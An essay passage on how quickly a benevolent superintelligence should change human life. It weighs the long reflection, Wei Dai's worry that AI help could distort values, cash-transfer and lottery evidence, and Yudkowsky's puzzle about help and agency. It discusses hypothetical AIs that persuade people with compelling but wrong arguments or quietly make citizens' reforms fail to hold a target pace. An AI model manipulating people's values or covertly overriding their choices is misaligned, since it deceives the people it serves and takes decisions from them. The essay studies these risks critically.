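The village also can't choose among the town's inventions as freely as it might like. *Why the Culture Wins* (Sci Phi Journal, 2017) defends Marx's view that technology and social structure depend on each other, so a society can't combine them in any way it pleases. In Marx's example, the hand-mill goes with feudal lords and the steam-mill with industrial capitalists. If the villagers took the treatment and kept their inheritance custom, their children would wait many centuries for a farm. If they refused the treatment but bought the town's robots, the farms would no longer need heirs to work them.

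The town would also be able to outvote the village on shared questions, because the village's share of the district's population falls from half to 37 per cent. Most of the town's voters would be the same people who accepted the treatment, while the village would have to persuade each new generation to refuse it.

The arrangement seems tolerable because adults can reverse a refusal until they die, and because ageing harms nobody until long after childhood. It would work less well if the town had accepted higher intelligence instead, with children starting at five. By the time Pablo was old enough to choose, he might be unable to follow his cousins' conversation, and it might be too late to catch up.

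## Postponing irreversible decisions until people have had time to think

The pace of change could depend on whether choices can be undone. A benevolent AI could make people safe, healthy and rich as fast as it liked, while people put off irreversible choices. For example, a villager who refuses the cure for ageing can still change her mind, but a child who misses an early boost to her intelligence may never catch up.

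An AI that sorted changes by whether people can reverse them would allow them in a different order from one that put the most urgent needs first. It could let a town try a new kind of marriage tomorrow, since the town could drop the experiment in ten years if it went badly. It would delay sending a fleet of probes to claim other galaxies, even if the launch upset nobody, because people could not undo it.

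### The long reflection

The best-known version of this idea is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity is safe but postpones irreversible decisions until it has thought about its values. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized it. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord placed it second in a three-phase plan. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself and keep it low, then work out what a really good future would be, and only then build it.

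Safety has to come before a long reflection because small risks add up over time. As *What is existential security* explains, even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually if the risk never falls. Ord puts the chance of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects at about one in six this century. At that rate, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of getting through 10,000 years. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 1,000 per century. A benevolent superintelligence could presumably cut the risk that far, so the reflection could begin soon after it arrived.

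Ord's examples of changes that should wait include genetic improvements to human biology and giving people the freedom to take on new biological forms. He thinks life and progress would continue in most other areas, and suggests the Renaissance as a comparison.

Ord suggests that this reflection should last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. These periods seem more reasonable when compared with the time humanity may have left. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought would be the same share of its existence as seven hours are of an 80-year life. But even someone with the 1,400-year lifespan in Bostrom's calculation would live through only about a seventh of those 10,000 years, so most of the people who began the reflection would die before anyone acted on it.

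Ord also sets a high standard for the discussion. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, not just a truce between today's factions. If people's values differ too much for agreement, he would settle for the best compromise they could reach. He admits that current political debate falls far short of this standard, but he is somewhat hopeful because few people are fighting over the answers yet.

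A superintelligence could perhaps do 10,000 years of moral philosophy in an afternoon, but MacAskill has called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AIs supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people make the judgements. This help could still greatly shorten the time people need to reflect, because they wouldn't have to find every argument themselves.

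MacAskill was still wary of settling things early when Wiblin interviewed him in February 2026. He argued against aiming for any specific utopia, because nobody knows enough about what the best future would be. Making today's best guesses permanent could prevent people from correcting errors they can't yet see.

### Hanson's objection

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that nobody could prevent irreversible change for centuries without controlling nearly everything. People tend to make similar small choices at around the same time, and within a few decades these can add up to broad changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Cars reshaped cities without anyone voting for it, and few countries could now afford to rebuild those cities for horses. Preventing this kind of gradual change would mean supervising everybody, rather than stopping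 a few governments from doing one thing, as in preventing a nuclear war. Hanson thinks any institution that supervised everybody would deserve the name "world government".

Hanson also doubts that the long reflection would ever end. He thinks people would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, Felix Stocker also asks why people would want to stop if they could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years.

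The first half of Hanson's objection matters less here, because a benevolent superintelligence could already do what a world government would do, but the second half still applies. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Hanson adds that a central power strong enough to promote reflection might itself lock in humanity's values. MacAskill recognises part of this problem in his "lock-in paradox", which is that people may have to make a few institutions permanent to stop somebody from doing the same to everything.

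The length of the reflection would depend heavily on the rule for ending it. Suppose 100 communities vote once a century on whether to continue, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to. If one community is enough to prolong the reflection, the chance of it ending at each vote is about 0.6 per cent, so it would last about 17,000 years on average. If instead all 100 must agree to continue, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the reflection would almost certainly end at the first vote. A simple majority rule would avoid both extremes, but it could let 51 communities make a permanent decision for the other 49.

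In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's essay, one commenter would postpone only changes that people couldn't reverse even in principle, and allow many that would be extremely hard to reverse. Another replied that reversing something is always a matter of effort and coordination, so nothing short of extinction is irreversible if a large enough effort counts as possible.

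The second commenter is right that there is no sharp line, but an AI could still treat the extreme cases differently. It would be absurd to hold back a new kind of car for a thousand years because cities might grow around it, but holding back the settlement of other galaxies would interfere with hardly anyone's life. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few narrow areas for a limited time, and Ord wants most of life to continue, so they may disagree less than the title of Hanson's essay suggests.

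A narrower reflection would also ease the worry, raised in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. People often revise their moral views after living with something new, and they would have few chances to do so in a world that had stopped changing.

Whether to postpone a cure for ageing depends heavily on what counts as irreversible. A commenter in the same discussion thought it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while banning, for the next thousand years, anything that let people live past 120. A reader of Hanson's essay suggested starting with lives of 10,000 years, during which people could decide whether they wanted a million. Anyone who regretted the cure could presumably start ageing again, but nobody can reverse a death. The cure's social effects, such as dictators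 who never grow old, might be harder to undo.

### How help could distort people's values

The long reflection relies on people's values staying sound while they think. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that a well-meaning AI could damage those values.

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning. A program trained to recognise animals in photographs usually does well on pictures like the ones it learned from, but it may fail on unusual ones. Someone can fool it into calling a cat a dog by altering the picture so slightly that no person would notice. Dai suspects that human values have a similar weakness. They developed in a narrow range of conditions, and outside that range people's judgements about what is good may be little better than random.

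A benevolent AI could distort people's values in several ways. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could offer pleasures that parts of the mind can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for whatever produces the strongest reaction, which is also how an enemy would look for a weak spot. And if people asked for help with a moral question, it might give them an extremely persuasive argument that was wrong. The AI would then go on serving the distorted values.

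One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing to check them against except the values themselves. Dai answered that if someone's reactions in very strange conditions are close to random, it doesn't seem right to treat them as that person's real values. Another reader pointed out that people can reason carefully and notice when their intuitions mislead them. Dai agreed that this often protects people from one another, but he doubted that it would protect them from a far more capable persuader. He suggested that cults and Nazism might be cases where it had already failed.

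A benevolent superintelligence might also foresee the problem and avoid it, because it would want to keep people's values intact and would be better than they are at spotting bad arguments. But some choices would depend on what people want, and Dai thinks the AI might have no way to ask them without influencing the answer. It would then either be so cautious that it got little done or risk corrupting people despite trying hard not to.

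Reflection can also lead people to worse decisions. One of Dai's readers trusts low-level instincts more than moral theories. He imagines a person whose theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, but who feels instinctively that killing so many is wrong. A society that spent 10,000 years on moral argument would have many opportunities to talk itself out of such instincts.

Slower change can remove the distortion, rather than only spread it out, if people can correct their mistakes. Suppose, for example, that the AI makes 100 changes, and each leaves people with one mistaken value. If they never notice, they end up with 100 mistaken values whether the changes take ten years or a thousand. Now suppose they correct 5 per cent of their remaining mistakes each year.

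| Time taken to make all 100 changes | Mistakes when the changes end | Mistakes in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 80 | about 1 |
| 100 years | about 20 | about 20 |
| 1,000 years | about 2 | about 2, with 90 changes still to come |

Slower change keeps the number of mistaken values low at any one time. But the society that changed fastest has almost none left by year 100, because it has had 90 years to recover. That society is in danger during the first few decades, when people hold dozens of mistaken values and might act on them in ways that nobody can undo. If they postponed permanent decisions until they had corrected those values, they could have the benefits of fast change and still decide with sound values.

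Postponing irreversible decisions would fail if the early changes damaged people's ability to notice mistakes. Someone addicted to an irresistible game, for example, might never look for what was wrong with it. Delaying the game by fifty years wouldn't help her much, so the AI would do better not to offer it. The AI could also withhold its most persuasive moral arguments, at least until other people had tried to find flaws in them.

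### A century in a decade

Fast change would also force people to make permanent decisions sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort could grow 25-fold, because the computing power available for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold each year and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. Once AIs did as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

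To show what such rapid change might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, starting in 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb some 200 days later. When the European empires break up, 30 new countries write their constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and the others would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

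If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time, but people can't think, learn or talk to each other ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the century's technology arrived at its usual speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions would struggle as well if a century of change were packed into a decade. A country that votes every four years would hold only two or three elections during that change, instead of 25. In 2020, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. At the faster pace, as much would happen during that month as now happens in most of a year.

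MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about decisions involving new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, the ownership of resources beyond Earth, and the treatment of digital beings. A benevolent superintelligence could deal with the first two by stopping anyone from building the weapons or seizing power. The other two would remain, because they depend on what people value as well as on preventing harm.

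MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help people decide faster, perhaps much faster, though human brains and official timetables would still cause delays. The timetables are easier to shorten. A parliament can cut a notice period by passing a law, and an AI could draft the law, find its faults and explain it to every member in the same afternoon. It could also negotiate with 200 governments at once. But somebody who hears a good argument against her religion may need years to decide whether she accepts it, and a better adviser won't necessarily make that much quicker. If the AI pressed her to decide sooner, it would risk the kind of distortion that Dai describes.

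They don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Much of their paper is about what people should do before superintelligence arrives, because some decisions will have to be made before it can help. A benevolent AI that already controlled the pace would have an easier task, because it could deliver a century of medical progress in ten years and postpone the treaty on who owns the galaxy.

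### What makes a decision irreversible

People will undo a decision only if doing so is physically possible, somebody has the power to do it, and people still want to. A decision can therefore become permanent even when the technology to reverse it exists.

Settling space could be physically irreversible. A probe travelling towards another galaxy at close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch, and if it carried instructions for building a civilisation, it would also carry the values of the people who launched it. The nearest large galaxies are millions of light years away, so waiting a few centuries to launch would delay arrival by only a tiny fraction of the travel time.

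Claims within the solar system could become permanent because of the power they gave their owners. If one country owned most of the solar system, it might soon be too strong for anyone to make it share. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this view of history contentious. An AI could often keep such claims reversible by limiting how long they lasted. A company could start mining an asteroid next year on a fifty-year lease, as long as the AI made sure the lease ended.

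Whether to give digital minds rights is a harder question, because either answer might be permanent. If people gave them the vote and let them copy themselves, a million digital minds whose number doubled every month would outnumber humanity within 14 months, and could then block any attempt to take the vote away. If people gave them no rights and they turned out to be able to suffer, vast numbers of them might suffer before anyone corrected the mistake.

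People could postpone the question of AI consciousness by not creating AIs that might be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls this the "Avoidance Strategy" and points out that people disagree about when it would apply. The ban is meant for cases where it is uncertain whether an AI is conscious, but some people confidently deny that today's language models are conscious, while others think it is an open question. Waiting might not settle the matter either. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some present-day AIs may already have wellbeing, that people may never know for certain, and that they may be creating new kinds of beings faster than their social practices can adjust. A superintelligence might find the answer, but it would already exist by then, so the ban would come too late to cover it.

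A change to human motivation could be permanent even if the AI could quickly reverse it, because people might no longer want it reversed. If everyone had a treatment that removed restlessness, for example, there might be nobody restless enough to ask for their old brain back, even if the AI had kept a record of it. The AI could keep the decision open by making the treatment wear off unless people renewed it, or by making sure that many people never had it. Neither precaution would be necessary for a painkiller, because a patient who is no longer in pain can still decide to stop taking it.

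Humanity could also ruin its future without ever making an irreversible decision. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people might follow a bad path for millions of years and never turn back, even though they could at any time. An AI that postponed only irreversible decisions would never have a reason to intervene.

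## Whether people are harmed when life improves quickly

The idea that good fortune can hurt people if it comes too fast is older than AI. In *Suicide* (1897), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that suicides rise in times of sudden prosperity as well as sudden ruin. He thought people learn from ordinary life what they can reasonably hope for, and that in a boom they lose that sense of limits and want more than they can get. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler warned more broadly that too much change in too short a time leaves people stressed and disoriented.

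To test these claims, researchers would need to compare people whose lives improved quickly with people whose lives improved just as much, but more slowly. They would also need a group whose lives didn't improve, because a fast improvement could do people less good than a slow one and still be better than none. Even if a fast cure left patients slightly less happy than a slow one, few would choose to stay ill longer to get the slow one.

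Such comparisons are rare in history. The closest come from experiments that give people money, a much simpler benefit than anything a superintelligence would offer.

### The same money at different speeds

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, studied 295 villages in two poor counties of Kenya, where 85 per cent of households had gone hungry at some point in the previous year. The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people's phones, paid every adult in 195 of these villages. Chance decided which villages got which kind of payment:

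- In 71 villages, each adult received about $500 within two months.
- In 80 villages, each adult received $0.75 a day, in monthly payments, for two years. This came to roughly the same value.
- In 44 villages, the monthly payments were the same size but would continue for 12 years.

The other 100 villages received nothing. The lump sum was worth more than a third of an average household's yearly spending, so it was a large and sudden improvement.

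The researchers surveyed the villages about two years after payments began, when all three groups had received about the same amount. The table gives the average in the villages without cash and how much the other villages differed from it.

| | No cash | Lump sum | Monthly for 2 years | Monthly for 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0 to 60, higher is worse) | 16.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
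| People above the cut-off for likely depression | 47% | −4 points | −7 points | −8 points |
| Rating of one's own life (0 to 10) | 4.4 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Businesses per village | 73 | +15 | +3 | +10 |

People who got cash were less depressed than people who got none, regardless of how the cash was paid. But the lump sum reduced depression only about half as much as the 12-year payments did. People's ratings of their own lives rose by the same amount in all three groups.

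The lump-sum villages also changed the most, with the largest increase in businesses and 13 per cent more households than villages that received no cash. Depression fell least there despite the economic growth, which partly fits Toffler's warning.

Other explanations are possible. More than nine in ten households on monthly payments had been paid in the previous 40 days, while nobody in the lump-sum villages had, so the monthly groups may just have had a more recent reason to be cheerful. The 12-year group could also look forward to ten more years of income, so the two-year group is the fairer comparison with the lump-sum group. A gap as large as the one between those two groups would occur by chance about one time in ten. Banerjee and colleagues had not expected the trial to be large enough to detect differences among the three groups.

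One suggested explanation for lump-sum recipients' worry is that they had put their money into a business and had nothing more coming if it failed. Paying them more slowly would ease this fear of running out only while the payments lasted. A patient whose cure is permanent would not have this worry.

The survey also covers only one point in time. People in the lump-sum villages had received all their money almost two years earlier, while the others were still collecting theirs. If the lump sum brought more relief in the first few months, the survey would have missed it.

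On some other measures, the lump sum did at least as well. Domestic violence fell in all three groups, but only the fall in the lump-sum villages was clearly more than chance. The share of children scoring well in the exam at the end of primary school rose by 8 percentage points in those villages, from 57 per cent, with no clear rise in the other two groups. In a later phone survey, people in villages that had received cash also reported seeing fewer neighbours drink every day.

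People in the 12-year villages felt slightly less in control of their lives than people who received nothing, although the difference was borderline significant. If the effect is real, dependence on a giver is a more likely cause than speed, because their money came slowly and would keep coming for longest.

An earlier, smaller GiveDirectly trial in Kenya also varied the speed of payment, giving 193 poor households a lump sum worth about $400 in local purchasing power and 173 others the same amount in nine monthly payments. According to *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income*, general mental health did not differ between the groups. The monthly payments did more to keep people fed, but people who got a lump sum had lower levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. The review suggests that waiting for payments may itself have been stressful.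 The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in well-being, and each lump sum arrived in a randomly chosen month, so some households had held their money for much longer than others.

When GiveDirectly let households in another programme choose between a lump sum and smaller payments of the same total value, the households overwhelmingly chose the lump sum. A family that wants a cow or a metal roof can't easily buy it a little at a time, and saving is hard without a bank account. Many changes that an AI might make, such as building a bridge or giving a course of vaccines, would also provide much less than half their benefit when half done.

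### Help that comes too late

A slow payment can also arrive after the recipient needed it. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 Kenyan villages, using records of over 100,000 births. The cash reduced deaths before age one by 48 per cent and deaths before age five by 45 per cent. Women worked about half as much around the time they gave birth, and hospital births rose by 45 per cent.

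The effect faded quickly when the money came more than three months before or after the birth. A family that received its $1,000 in equal payments over two years would have had only about $250 in the six months around the birth. The trial didn't test slower payments, so it doesn't compare speeds directly, and nobody knows whether $250 would have been enough. But it shows that a benefit can lose most of its value within months, even though the money is still worth the same amount.

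The main difficulty is that the cash caused a temporary 10 per cent rise in births, so it may have changed which families had babies. But Walker and colleagues found the largest fall in deaths among children conceived before the money arrived, whose families could not have decided to have them because of it.

### Sudden wealth in Sweden

The Kenyan trials were too short to show whether a sudden gain harms people after ten or twenty years, but lotteries can help answer that question. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had faced the same odds but won different amounts, or nothing. Most of the evidence comes from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000. A $100,000 prize was about two years' income for a typical household in the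 study.

Each $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain showed no sign of fading, and it was slightly larger among people who had won at least 11 years earlier.

Happiness and mental health rose by even less, and those rises could be due to chance. For anyone worried about the speed of improvement, the more important result is that the average effect on mental health is unlikely to be much worse than a fall of about 0.1 points per $100,000 on a scale from 12 to 48, which is the lower end of the usual margin of error. Lindqvist and colleagues also report that most winners spend their money slowly and work only a little less than before, contrary to the popular story.

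Some players won a monthly income of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years instead of a lump sum. Only the lump-sum winners showed clear gains, though the monthly winners should have done better if sudden wealth were the problem. However, the monthly prizes were worth more on average, and each extra dollar may do less for someone who has already won a lot. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of how quickly the money was paid from the effect of how much was paid.

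The survey couldn't test Durkheim's claim about suicide directly, because it left out anyone who had died. It also began five years after the latest wins, so it missed any crisis in the first months. The same researchers had found little sign in official health records that lottery wealth affected health, though winners took slightly fewer prescribed drugs for mental illness.

The larger problem is that a lottery win changes one person's bank balance but not her neighbours, the laws she lives under or the value of her skills. The Swedish results are good evidence against the idea that sudden plenty makes people miserable by inflating their desires, but poor evidence about what happens when everyone's world changes at once, which was Toffler's worry.

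### Windfalls for a whole community

The Qualla Boundary in North Carolina, home of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, is a partial exception, because the windfall there went to a whole community. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and shared part of the profits among its members. *Annual Research Review*, which covers American research on cash payments and young people's mental health, reports that symptoms of behavioural problems among adolescents then fell by 40 per cent, while emotional problems changed little.

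The casino also brought jobs and visitors, and it was not randomly assigned, so the cash may not explain all the benefits. But those changes make the case more useful here, because a new industry disrupts a small place far more than a cheque does. It also matters that the tribe chose to open the casino and decided how to divide the money.

The review covers ten studies of six groups of people. Six of the studies found improvements, three found no effect, and one found a mixture of the two. The improvements were mostly small or moderate. Most of the payments were also modest, and no country has ever received a windfall as large as an AI could provide.

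### When a whole country changes

Evidence about whole countries is much weaker, because no researcher can run a nation's history twice at different speeds.

Average incomes in China grew several-fold in the two decades after 1990. Life satisfaction did not rise to match, and for part of that time it seems to have fallen. Toffler might have expected this. But suicide became much rarer over the same period, the opposite of what Durkheim's theory predicts. Neither trend shows the effect of speed alone. Many workers lost secure jobs in state companies during the 1990s, which would probably have made them unhappy at any pace. Millions of people also left the countryside, where pesticides had been a common means of suicide.

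After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and some of its neighbours sold off state industries within a few years, and deaths among working-age men rose steeply in some of these countries. This is often cited as an example of reform that went too fast, though researchers have disagreed about how much the speed of the sales contributed. Incomes collapsed at the same time, so life was not improving quickly, and the same men might have died if the sales had been slower but incomes had fallen just as far.

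The Russian case is still a reason to change social rules carefully. People there had relied on state employers for their wages and often for housing and clinics, and many of these arrangements failed before anything replaced them. An AI that reorganised an economy could avoid that mistake by keeping the old arrangements running until the new ones worked. Any delay would be for building the replacements, which a superintelligence could do quickly.

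### Change brought by a stronger society

Greenland may be the most worrying case, because much of the change there was for the better. In the 1950s and 1960s Denmark, which governed the island, built towns, hospitals and modern housing. Tuberculosis, which had killed a great many Greenlanders, declined sharply. Suicide had been rare, but from the 1970s it became very common among young people and has remained so.

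The speed of the change could have contributed to the harm. People who had grown up in hunting families had to raise children for a life they barely knew, and customs that had helped young people through bad years may have disappeared before new ones developed. The argument for stable social rules relies on a similar mechanism. The harm also fell heavily on people who were children at the time or not yet born, so a survey taken when the new hospitals opened would not have shown it.

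But speed was only one of many things that went wrong. The authorities encouraged people to leave small settlements and closed some. Danish became the language of success at school and work, and Danes held many of the best jobs. Alcohol became easier to buy. Officials in Copenhagen made most large decisions. If Denmark had done all this over eighty years instead of twenty, Greenlanders would still have lost their villages and their say in how they were governed. If Greenlanders had planned the change themselves, it might have gone much better even at a fast pace. The hospitals are the part of the programme least likely to have caused the suicides, so the case gives little reason to have treated tuberculosis more slowly.

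Some small groups, mostly in the Amazon, still have almost no contact with the outside world, and people disagree about whether anyone should approach them. Those who favour planned contact argue that loggers, miners or missionaries will eventually reach most of these groups, and that a meeting with doctors present would kill far fewer people than an accidental one. Opponents reply that many groups avoid outsiders on purpose, often after earlier massacres, and that governments have rarely kept promises of medical care and protection. These opponents would rather guard the land and let the groups decide whether to come out.

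Most of the danger to isolated peoples from contact with outsiders has little to do with speed. Such contact still looks like a good parallel for humanity's first years with a superintelligence, since a far stronger society would be deciding how much of its world to share. Contact kills mainly through infections such as influenza and measles, to which isolated people have little or no immunity. Vaccines and doctors would help a great deal, but spreading visits over fifty years would not make the visitors any less infectious. People also die or go hungry after contact because outsiders take their land, which is theft even when it happens gradually.

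If a group of 200 people already had vaccines, secure land and a doctor who would come when called, it would make sense to ask how quickly they should get steel tools, schools and phones, and whether their customs could survive all three arriving in one year. No actual contact has tested this, because contact has always brought other harms too, such as disease and loss of land.

Opponents of contact with isolated groups argue mainly that the groups have not consented, an objection that would apply to slow contact as much as to fast contact. The objection is also weaker against an AI that offers help only to people who know what they are refusing. An isolated group that avoids outsiders may never have heard of antibiotics, so refusing contact doesn't mean it has refused medicine.

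### How large the harm would have to be

None of the studies found a harm from speed large enough to justify years of delay in saving lives. The Kenyan trial allows a rough comparison. If an AI could complete its changes in either two months or two years, the gap would be about the same as that between the trial's lump sum and its two-year payments. If deaths fell evenly to almost none during the transition, the slower choice would lead to about 57 million more deaths. If each of those people lost only 40 years of life, the average that people alive today have left, the loss shared among 8.3 billion people would be about 100 days each.

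The lump sum left about 3 more adults in every 100 above the cut-off for likely depression than the two-year payments did. If speed alone caused this, the effect lasted two years, and a year of such depression is only half as good as an ordinary year, the average loss would be about 11 days of ordinary life per adult. The harm would have to be about nine times as large to justify the slower choice, or more than 300 times as large if the people who died would otherwise have lived for 1,400 years.

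An AI could change people's lives far more than $500 does, so a harm nine times as large is not hard to imagine. A harm three hundred times as large is much harder to imagine. It would be worse than everyone being deeply depressed for the whole two years. In the earlier model of gradual change, a ten-year transition is the best choice only if a one-year transition does as much harm as 3.1 billion deaths. If each death takes away 40 years of life, that is like taking 15 years from everyone on Earth.

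A lasting harm would add up to much more. At its worst, Greenland's suicide rate was around one person in a thousand a year. If rapid change caused that many extra suicides worldwide, about 8 million more people would die each year. After 37 years, those deaths would equal the 310 million expected during a ten-year transition. A harm like Greenland's could therefore matter as much as a decade's delay if it lasted more than a generation and slower change would have prevented it. Nobody has shown that slower change would have prevented it in Greenland. An AI would also have those 37 years to notice the suicides among young people and act to reduce them.

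If an AI ended disease first, it would still have a reason to change language, work and family life slowly. Rapid change could repeat what happened in Greenland, where suicide rates rose as the country quickly modernized.

### What a better helper might change

None of these people had a helper that was both benevolent and highly competent. A lottery company has no interest in how its winners cope. Danish officials may have meant well, but they couldn't foresee what would happen to the children, and they often didn't ask. GiveDirectly also meant well and sent money reliably, but it could do nothing else. It couldn't tell a worried farmer which business would succeed, notice that she had stopped sleeping, or replace what she lost when the business failed.

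A superintelligence could do all of that, so change at the same speed might do much less harm if it were in charge. It could also try a change in a few willing towns and compare them with towns still waiting for it, much as the Kenyan researchers did, and slow down if people there began to suffer. But it would have to watch for longer than two years, because in Greenland the worst harm appeared only when the children had grown up.

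A superintelligence's competence would also let it change far more of people's lives than any charity or colonial government has. Nobody has studied what happens when work, family law and human intelligence all improve within a few years. The evidence is strongest for changes that add to what people have without changing the rest of their lives, such as cash and hospital births, and weakest for new social rules and changes to people's minds.

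## Who is in charge when an AI sets the pace

Danish officials decided both what would change in Greenland and how fast. A benevolent superintelligence could avoid most of their mistakes and still repeat that one. Suppose it limits change to what people can absorb, so that nobody suffers adaptation harm. People might then live at a comfortable pace that none of them chose, because the superintelligence decided how much change they could absorb, how much discomfort was too much, and which changes should come first.

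The AI can't avoid affecting the pace of change. If it offers a cure this year, medicine changes this year. If it stays out of medicine, it allows people to keep dying until human researchers find the cure. But it can choose how much of the outcome depends on what people do.

### Two ways that help can weaken people

In *Free to Optimize*, one of the fun-theory essays, Yudkowsky describes helping someone as pushing her future in roughly the direction she is already pushing it. A human helper leaves her plenty to do, because he can't foresee every result of her choices or seize every opportunity she might have noticed. Parents are the nearest thing people have known to a helper much cleverer than themselves, but a superintelligence could plan a person's life in detail, which even parents can't do for a child.

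Yudkowsky sees two dangers in such help. It may be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her, as when a student will get top marks whatever she writes in an exam. Or the person may trust the help so much that she stops trying, even though her choices still matter. Yudkowsky has noticed this in some children of very rich parents. A daughter with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund could still do almost anything, but she needs to do very little, and some children in her position never become strong.

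An AI might deal with the second danger by altering people so that they kept trying no matter how much help they expected, but Yudkowsky, as usual, would rather change people's surroundings than their minds. He finds the first danger more interesting and explains it with a puzzle about money.

### The $250 gift

An AI wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000. It studies her mind and circumstances and forecasts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She works as she would have anyway and ends up with $1,000,000.

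One view is that she made 99.975 per cent of the money, and another is that she decided nothing, because she was always going to have a million. If she had been going to spend her life on the sofa, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole amount.

Suppose a different AI gives her $1,000,000 and lets her earn what she can on top. She ends up with $1,999,750. This gift is 4,000 times as large, but on Yudkowsky's second view it interferes less with her life. The table shows why by adding two cases in which she would have earned less.

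| What she would earn by herself | Gift from the first AI | Her total | Gift from the second AI | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The first AI gives her $1,000,000 minus whatever she earns, so her total is always $1,000,000. The second AI's gift is fixed, so every extra dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. An AI that reduced its gift by fifty cents for each dollar she earned would be halfway between them.

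An obvious objection is that a woman's choices do matter, because if she stops working once the first AI has handed over $250 and gone, she will have only $250. Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a philosophers' puzzle about a being that predicts what someone will choose and uses the prediction to decide in advance whether to put money in a box. If the prediction is accurate enough, a person who would have chosen differently would have found a different sum in the box. Likewise, a woman who was going to stop working would have received more than $250. The objection works only if she can do something the AI didn't predict, which would be very hard if the AI is a superintelligence.

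One commenter on the essay said that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. Another added that the outcome should change in proportion to the change in her actions.

In Yudkowsky's next, harder version of the puzzle, an AI gives her $1,000,000 because it has forecast her earnings and wants her to finish with exactly $1,999,750. The amounts are the same as before, but this AI would have adjusted its gift to any other forecast, so she is in the same position as the first woman. An observer could discover this only by seeing how the AI treated people who worked harder or less hard than she did, or by knowing how it was designed. One reader doubted that someone who cared so little about how she came by her money would care so much about how an AI chose the sum.

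The larger gift keeps the link between her work and her wealth, but it may make her less inclined to work, which is the trust-fund problem. The puzzle leaves this out because it holds her effort fixed.

The link also matters more in some activities than in others. Yudkowsky writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it, so long as somebody did. He cares about the link when doing the thing is a large part of the point, as it is in making a life for himself.

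### Whether the speed depends on people

The same test works for the pace of change. Suppose an AI judges that a country can absorb ten major reforms in a decade. If its citizens manage only four, the AI supplies the other six. If they attempt fifteen, it quietly arranges for five to fail. The country holds real elections, and its citizens may even decide which reforms go through. But there are always ten, so when it comes to speed, the citizens are in the same position as the woman with the $250.

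Another AI ends disease and hunger, keeps the peace and leaves reform to the citizens, who may make four reforms, or nine, or fifteen. This AI has changed their lives far more than the first one did, and much faster, yet the speed at which their society changes still depends on them. So how much an AI does is a poor measure of how much control it takes. An AI that gives everyone a huge benefit once may leave people freer than one that makes small, well-judged adjustments throughout their lives.

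A ceiling on the number of reforms is less intrusive than a target. If the AI blocked reforms only after the thirtieth in a decade, most countries would never notice, and they would still choose how many to make within that limit. With a lower ceiling, the AI would be deciding for them more often.

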